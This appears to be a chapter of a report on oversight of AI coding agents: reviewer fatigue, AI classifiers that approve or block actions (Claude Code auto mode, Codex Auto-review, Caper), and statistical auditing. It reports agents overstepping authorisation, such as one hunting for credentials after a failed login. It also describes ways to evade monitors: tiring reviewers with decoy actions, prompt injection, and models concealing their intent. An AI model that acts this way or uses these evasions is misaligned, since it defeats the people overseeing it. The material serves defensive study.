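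Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of Yan's requests should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, in about two minutes total, so they had little time to get bored.

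Even so, participants let through four in ten of the unrequested actions. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the share of unrequested actions they blocked rises to about 68%. But 35% of participants also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

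Reviewers may become less careful over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

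Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have less to comment on. The reviewers were also checking finished code, which people can do at their own pace, while an agent that needs approval has to wait for an answer before it can continue.

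### Turan's model of a tired reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could let more harm through. Turan explored this with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

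where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews, 60% reliable on the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to the 125 agent actions from the labelling experiment described earlier. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer. If the threshold is too high, the software lets many dangerous actions through without review, and if it is too low, the reviewer gets tired from checking so many actions and approves dangerous ones by mistake. The table shows the threshold that worked best for each capacity.

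| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases. With a capacity of 25, it let through 57% of dangerous actions instead of 42%.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Suppose one malicious action is hidden behind 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions for review, the reviewer has already looked at 44 when the malicious one arrives, and approves it 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer has looked at 13 and catches it. The attacker can still get the malicious action approved by adding more harmless ones, and with about 250 of them the two policies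 do equally badly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have warned of attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to the behaviour of real people. The curve makes reviewers worse as their load grows, so it isn't surprising that reviewing less turns out to be better. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a break, and two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. The labelling experiment used AI personas instead of people, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turan acknowledges these limits and proposes a study with people.

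The simulated reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%, while the testers in Anthropic's trial caught about 17% when they were fresh. The model may therefore be correct that fatigue matters but still greatly overestimate what a rested person would catch.

### Asking only about serious actions

Several companies have concluded that agents should ask for approval less often. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that people should review only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. In their own submissions, Perplexity and Anthropic described approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking about every action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks.

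Developers already sort requests this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. No longer asking for approval to read files would remove many interruptions, but reading can be dangerous when a file contains passwords or customer data. Of the developers surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

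Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions, spread evenly over 100 prompts, and the user catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those after that, roughly as in Anthropic's trial. The user stops 1.1 of the ten on average. If a filter removes 50 harmless prompts and keeps all ten dangerous ones, the average rises to 1.7. That is a clear improvement for less work, but more than eight dangerous actions still get through.

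The gain could be smaller still. In another part of the experiment by Yan, an AI model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than people who had to approve every action. A session of 18 actions is too short to show much benefit from preventing fatigue, but the result suggests that some people approve unrequested actions because they don't mind them or don't see the problem. Cutting the number of prompts won't change that.

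Users could also decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. Yan had a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most of the decisions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action, and nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this. A developer who wants fewer prompts will probably have to choose sensible defaults rather than leave the choice to users.

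### Asking about the plan

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject them. A safe plan can still be a clumsy way to do the job, while few people would object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

Reviewing a plan also takes less time than approving each action. If a plan covers 50 actions and takes ten minutes to read, the user spends a tenth of the time they would spend checking each action for two minutes. Plan review also helps with the problems developers run into most. Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had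 asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A user can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent has done anything.

Dangerous actions are harder to catch by reading an agent's plan because agents often improvise them. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials. The user could have read the plan carefully without learning that this would happen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

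Plan approval therefore needs software that can detect when the agent departs from the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted it to check with them before leaving the original plan, compared with 34% of the rest. If the software is too strict, users will be back to answering constant prompts. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder with one command might reasonably try another command.

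### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better-chosen prompts are enough. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. On this view, asking for approval less often could also do harm, because someone who approves three actions a day has more attention for each but may no longer understand the project well enough to judge them.

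Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging. They show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have stopped reading prompts and started watching for signs of trouble. That works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but much less well when a single command can wipe a disk.

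Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build tools around what a reviewer can realistically do. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so the user can judge related actions at once. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such before-and-after comparisons were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without a close look. A batch review comes too late for irreversible actions, unless the agent has been working on a copy. For high-stakes actions, the tool could instead slow the user down, for example by asking which assumption the approval depends on, or by having users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.

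Other proposals are for employers, who could require breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, divide long jobs into shifts, and have people regularly work without AI to keep their skills. With most coding agents today, the person who approves an action also benefits from finishing quickly, so employers could also give these roles to different people.

Employers could also test reviewers by planting known errors, much as Anthropic did in its trial. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands would catch at least six of the ten about 97% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Reviewers who miss too many could take a break or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.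 Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and stop looking for real ones.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that explanations can be wrong, can make people trust the agent too much, and don't relieve the fatigue of somebody who has been approving requests all afternoon. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet built such agents, and add that training models on users' approvals could make things worse, because a model may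 learn to sound confident if tired people approve whatever sounds that way.

Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedies. They took most of the remedies from research on other kinds of automation and haven't tested them on agents. People also tend to dislike tools that make them think harder. A user who already turns off ordinary prompts will turn off slower ones too, so these changes are most likely to work in organisations that can lock the settings.

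## AI reviewers that approve or block agent actions

When users turn off permission prompts, nobody checks what the agent does, so Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an AI reviewer that checks actions in the user's place. The reviewer doesn't get tired and can keep up with an agent that works all night. But it can misjudge an action, and its designers let many actions run without review.

### How auto mode sorts actions

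Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules before a classifier model judges any action. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run immediately, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed. However, auto mode sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

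Edits to files inside the project also run without review. Checking them would slow down ordinary programming, and developers can usually inspect and undo them with version control, software that records each change to the code.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of further agents. Anthropic has since added exceptions, which its *Permission modes* lists. Edits to certain protected files now go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project. A few commands, such as one that deletes the user's home folder, never get automatic approval. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

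### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker would plant instructions there. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

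The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, so it lacks some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs on "overeager" actions, in which an agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. With only the tool calls, and not the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard work that the user hasn't yet saved to version control.

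The classifier's instructions originally listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier compares an action with this list, then with a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent decided to do by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work within a code project). To authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, the user has to name the branch.

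A user can also add restrictions in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish anything yet. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find these restrictions, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### A strict check followed by a careful one

The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the quick check, so only the rest go through the slower reasoning.

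Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The quick check has to be strict because the reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the quick check stops, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. On these figures, the reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check had stopped and about 11% of the overeager ones. Releasing those overeager actions raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

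In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify an action this way, which may explain why the second stage lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

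The 17% is a rough estimate based on nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic has also changed the default underlying model since March, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the current rates could be quite different.

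### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything, so a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once. A developer can tolerate many more retries than interruptions to a person.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is dangerous. Using the quick check alone would then stop one more dangerous action for about every 9,600 actions checked, but it would also raise about 780 more false alarms. If a person spent two minutes on each false alarm, stopping that one action would take 26 hours of work. If the agent spent ten seconds on each instead, it would take just over two hours of computer time, which is reasonable for preventing serious damage.

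Retrying doesn't always work, because sometimes only one command will do the job. Auto mode also pauses after three denials in a row, or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. False alarms would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 reviewed actions with the quick check alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

Anthropic set these limits to stop an agent from repeatedly pushing for something the user wouldn't want. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. In practice, repeated attempts are usually similar, so the classifier will often block them all for the same reason.

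The limits have become weaker for agents that run unattended. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. A few false alarms can no longer end an overnight session, but the change also removes the final safeguard for unattended work.

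The number of denials is a poor measure of how much harm the classifier prevents. Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company, had included at least one denial. It called this evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session that sent 26 harmless actions to the classifier would also have a 10% chance of at least one denial.

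### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands, but it has no internet access. It has to ask for permission to do anything else. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent, rather than the user, answers these requests.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) described 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues call these figures illustrative because the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's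 configuration.

Because of the sandbox, about 93% of the actions never needed a decision. In its documentation, OpenAI advises users with too many requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that the agent often needs. It warns against broad exceptions, such as one for every command that starts with `python`.

The snapshot shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. OpenAI used artificial cases to measure how often the reviewer catches harmful actions. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of actions prompted by hidden malicious instructions in three categories, including leaking passwords. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz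 and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't rate them as serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed, so some of the misses are disagreements about what to block.

The false alarm rate is uncertain for a similar reason. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. People approve nearly everything, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have deserved a refusal and wouldn't count as false alarms.

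The Codex reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the results of tool calls and the agent's visible updates, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can occasionally look things up. The extra information could help it work out whether a computing job belongs to the user, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. The published rates don't show which approach is better, because the two companies used different test cases.

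Codex stops after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Counting only recent reviews suits long jobs because occasional false alarms spread over several hours don't accumulate toward the limit. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

OpenAI doesn't treat Auto-review as a guarantee. During testing, human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage within the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks actions.

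### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted or artificial actions can't measure how much harm happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's best evidence on this is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

The grading model scored severity from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code). "Serious" meant a score of at least 7. Anthropic found that manually approved sessions did worse at every severity level it tested.

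These percentages don't apply to Claude Code sessions in general, because they cover only sessions that a safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. This selection can also distort the comparison between manual and auto mode. Suppose 100 sessions of each kind did serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions in total but 4,200 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though equal numbers did serious harm. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had blocked something.

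The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, so an auto mode session may include many more actions, each of which could do harm. Counting harm per session would then make auto mode look worse than counting harm per action would. To work out which bias is larger, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the number of flagged and unflagged sessions of each kind.

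There is also weak evidence that Codex's protections work. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without a sandbox or Auto-review. This pattern would be expected if the protections worked, but also if most heavy users had turned them off.

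### Attacks by outside testers

In a two-week pilot before auto mode became the default, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would allow. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and some recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code and data it was protecting.

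Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. The separate set is the better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had seen. The published figures cover only attacks, so they don't measure whether the new version blocks more harmless work.

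Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates but describes design problems that the pilot revealed. One is when the reviewer should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop many changes that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it. Another problem is how to get informed consent from someone whose agent will be working for days. Apollo plans further tests whenever a developer releases a new reviewer or the agents become riskier, much like the triggers for reassessing a model.

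Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could take over an agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted attacks that would have done the user irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
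| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude's result was due more to the models than to auto mode. The models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks unaided, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had more effect, preventing about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but Codex still had the higher rate of successful attacks. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and they used their own connection to the web browser, which lacked protections in the companies' browser tools.

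### A test of vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and found that it did far worse (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 vague requests such as "clean up my stale job for ticket 4812". The 128 prompts covered four kinds of work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they could affect and how much damage a mistake could do.

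Each simulated environment contained items the user had authorised Claude to change and similar items that belonged to somebody else or lay outside the request. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the list of authorised items. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
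|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because it never reviews ordinary edits inside the project. The environments kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in project files, and when Claude couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list instead, though not to avoid review. In most projects, editing a list wouldn't delete anything from a company's storage, so the 81% probably overstates this problem. But some project files do control live systems, where being able to undo an edit later may not be enough.

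The 70.3% is harder to explain away, because it includes only actions that the classifier reviewed. Anthropic had given requests very similar to the ones in these tasks, "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job", as examples of what auto mode was designed to handle. Yet the classifier let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on the branch tasks and 17 of 32 on the job tasks. It also missed commands aimed at one wrong item more often than commands aimed at many, though Ji and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks explain part of this. A command that deletes a single branch looks routine unless the reviewer knows whose branch it is, and the classifier doesn't get the tool results that might show this.

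Auto mode still helped slightly overall. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no approval. When mistakes could do more damage, the classifier became stricter, mainly towards legitimate work. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode: artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
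| Auto mode: Apollo Research's attacks, after changes | 7% |
| Auto mode: commands planted in the tester trial | 11% |
| Auto mode: real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode: vague requests, all actions | 81% |
| Codex Auto-review: artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |

The tests used cases of very different difficulty, so these figures don't show that auto mode got better or worse, or that Codex has the better reviewer. A reviewer that misses 5% of blatantly dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones would miss 18% in a test where four in five actions are blatant and the rest are ambiguous, but 70% in a test where all are ambiguous. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

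The tests also counted different things. The 81% includes file edits that auto mode wasn't designed to review. OpenAI's rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so harm inside the sandbox can't count as a miss. The people who labelled the cases had different ideas of what was dangerous, and the companies changed their AI reviewers between tests.

To estimate how much harm would get through, a company would need to know how many of its agents' dangerous actions are blatant and how many are ambiguous. The lower rates may be roughly right for a team that gives agents precise instructions in a separate test environment. A team that asks agents to "tidy up" servers it shares with other departments should expect a rate closer to the one for vague requests, and would do better to restrict what the agents can access.

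### Judging a command by what it does

An AI reviewer that sees only a command's text may not be able to tell what the command will do, which is also a problem for users reading permission prompts. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes the files produced by an earlier build and then builds the program again. But which files it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so it could also delete the original source code.

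*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command with the internet disconnected. It records which files the command changes, whether it reads passwords and whether it tries to contact another computer. An AI reviewer then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

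Caper was tested on 682 programming tasks that could easily go wrong. Another 102 tasks were built so that a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of these had a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version was a false alarm.

| Approval method | Harm in 682 general tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
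| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper within Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own test program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because both used Claude Code with the same agent and the same reviewer model. Neither model came from Anthropic, so the auto mode figures show how well its design works with another company's model and may not match the product people use. Wu, Chen and colleagues created the tasks with hidden damage themselves, to test exactly the problem Caper solves. The improvement on the general tasks is smaller and probably a better guide to ordinary work.

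Observing the effects helped mostly by reducing false alarms. When the reviewer read the whole conversation but had no report of effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the tasks with hidden damage, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage, and the reviewer blocked only 1% of the harmless ones.

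The decision also has to come from a reviewer other than the agent. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, showed the agent what each command had changed and left it to the agent to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks with hidden damage, mostly because the agent never reversed anything in 36 of the 102 runs.

Caper adds little delay. The reviewer typically took about three seconds, roughly as long as it took without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command. Model costs rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. But agents finished fewer of the general tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), partly because they more often stopped or asked the user for help.

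Caper reviews only shell commands and observes each one only once. A program that behaves differently at another time could get past it, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Running a command before judging it works well for a script that deletes local files, because Caper can restore them. But Caper can't undo anything outside the saved environment, such as an email, a payment or a deletion on another company's server. The sandbox has to intercept those requests before they leave, and the reviewer then has to judge them without seeing what they would do.

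## Checking a sample and monitoring after the fact

Once an AI reviewer approves an action, the action runs and usually nobody looks at it again, so the developer may never find out if the approval was a mistake. Automated tests and compute thresholds have the same weakness, because people rarely look closely at updates that pass the tests or models that fall below the threshold. To learn what these methods miss, somebody has to examine cases that nothing flagged.

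### How a threshold hides its own misses

In the earlier example, Filter B flags about 48 of 10,000 agent actions a day, and reviewers find 8.3 of the 10 harmful ones on average. The other 1.7 are among the 9,952 actions that nobody reads. Suppose the agents start using a new tool that the filter handles badly, so that it misses half of the harmful actions. Almost three times as many harmful actions now get through, but reviewers find only five a day, so they think the agents have become safer.

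Reviewing a random selection of the unflagged cases solves this problem. The selection has to be random because reviewers who pick whatever looks suspicious tend to overlook the same cases as the filter. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes this for training a model that checks another model's answers. A judge, such as a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. If the judge saw only flagged answers, the checking model could avoid being caught in a mistake by flagging nothing. Random review exposes some of its misses, so the developer can penalise them.

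### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all cases is harmful, and reviewers examine *n* cases picked at random. The chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers find no harm in *n* random cases, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 harmless cases support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful, because a sample of that size would contain no harm less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher. A single harmful case among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

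Filter B's reviewers have time to check 152 unflagged actions a day, or 4,560 in a 30-day month. If all 4,560 were harmless, the upper limit on the share of unflagged actions that are harmful would be about 1 in 1,520, or 6.5 missed harmful actions a day. The reviewers also find 8.3 harmful actions a day among the flagged ones, so the filter could be missing as many as 44% of all harmful actions. The true figure is 17%, but establishing that would take many more months of checking.

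The rule assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. In Anthropic's trial, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the people reading a sample did no better, 3,000 apparently clean cases would support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 136 cases are harmful. They should do better, because no agent is waiting for their answer and they can see what the action did.

Random sampling is close to useless for very rare harms. To show that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, reviewers would need to check three million actions and find no harm in any of them. At two minutes each, that is about 50 years of work for one person. If one action in a million were harmful, a reviewer who checked 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of seeing a harmful one. At the same rate, the 10 million tool calls in Cursor's browser experiment would have included about ten.

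### Sampling risky actions more heavily

Reviewers can do much better if they know where the harm is likely to be. Suppose agents take 10 million unflagged actions in a month, of which 10,000 are irreversible. Ten of the irreversible actions are harmful and none of the others are, so the harm rate is 1 in a million overall but 1 in 1,000 among the irreversible ones. People have time to review 4,000 actions.

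If they pick the 4,000 at random from all 10 million, they will almost certainly find nothing. Reviewing 3,000 irreversible actions and 1,000 others instead would give them a 97% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and they would find three on average.

| | Irreversible actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the month | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Reviewed | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions found | 3 | 0 |
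| Actions that each reviewed one represents | 3.3 | 9,990 |
| Estimated harmful actions | 10 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit | 23 | About 30,000 |

Dividing the three harmful actions by the 4,000 sampled would give a rate 750 times too high, because irreversible actions make up a far larger share of the sample than of ordinary work. Reweighting corrects this. Reviewers checked three in ten of the irreversible actions, so each harmful one they found represents about 3.3, and the estimate comes to ten in 10 million.

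The last row is much less reassuring about the other group. A thousand clean reviews can't rule out 30,000 harmful actions among nearly 10 million. The estimate is also unstable, since a single harmful action in the sample would raise it from zero to 9,990. Checking so few actions is sensible only if the harm they could do is minor or easy to reverse, so the method depends on putting actions in the right group. If the software fails to recognise a type of irreversible action, reviewers will hardly ever look at it.

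### A threshold that adjusts to its misses

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses random checks to keep adjusting the threshold for expert review. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below the threshold and a small random sample of those above it. The user chooses what share of the AI's errors may go unreviewed.

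Suppose that share is 10%, and experts spot-check 5% of the decisions above the threshold. When a spot check finds an error, there are probably about 20 like it, so the threshold rises sharply and experts review more decisions. When experts find an error below the threshold, the review is working as intended, so the threshold drops slightly. A spot-checked error moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error below it, and the rises and drops balance when 10% of errors escape.

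Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works however poor the confidence scores are, although poor scores mean more reviews. On average, the share of errors that escapes differs from the target by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / number of errors

where *η* sets how far the threshold moves each time and *γ* is the share of spot checks. If *η* is 0.1 and *γ* is 5%, the numerator is 30. After 3,000 errors, the result is within one percentage point of the target. After 30 errors, the guarantee is worthless, because it allows a difference of 100 points.

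The method suits frequent errors better than rare disasters. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged 7,040 answers to unsafe requests. People had rated about 30% of the answers unsafe. The share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. On a second set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three versions tested let slightly too many errors through. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. They also offer a variant for rare errors, which limits missed errors as a share of all decisions. But if only one action in a million is harmful, a reviewer can meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 without checking anything.

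### Passing or rejecting a whole batch

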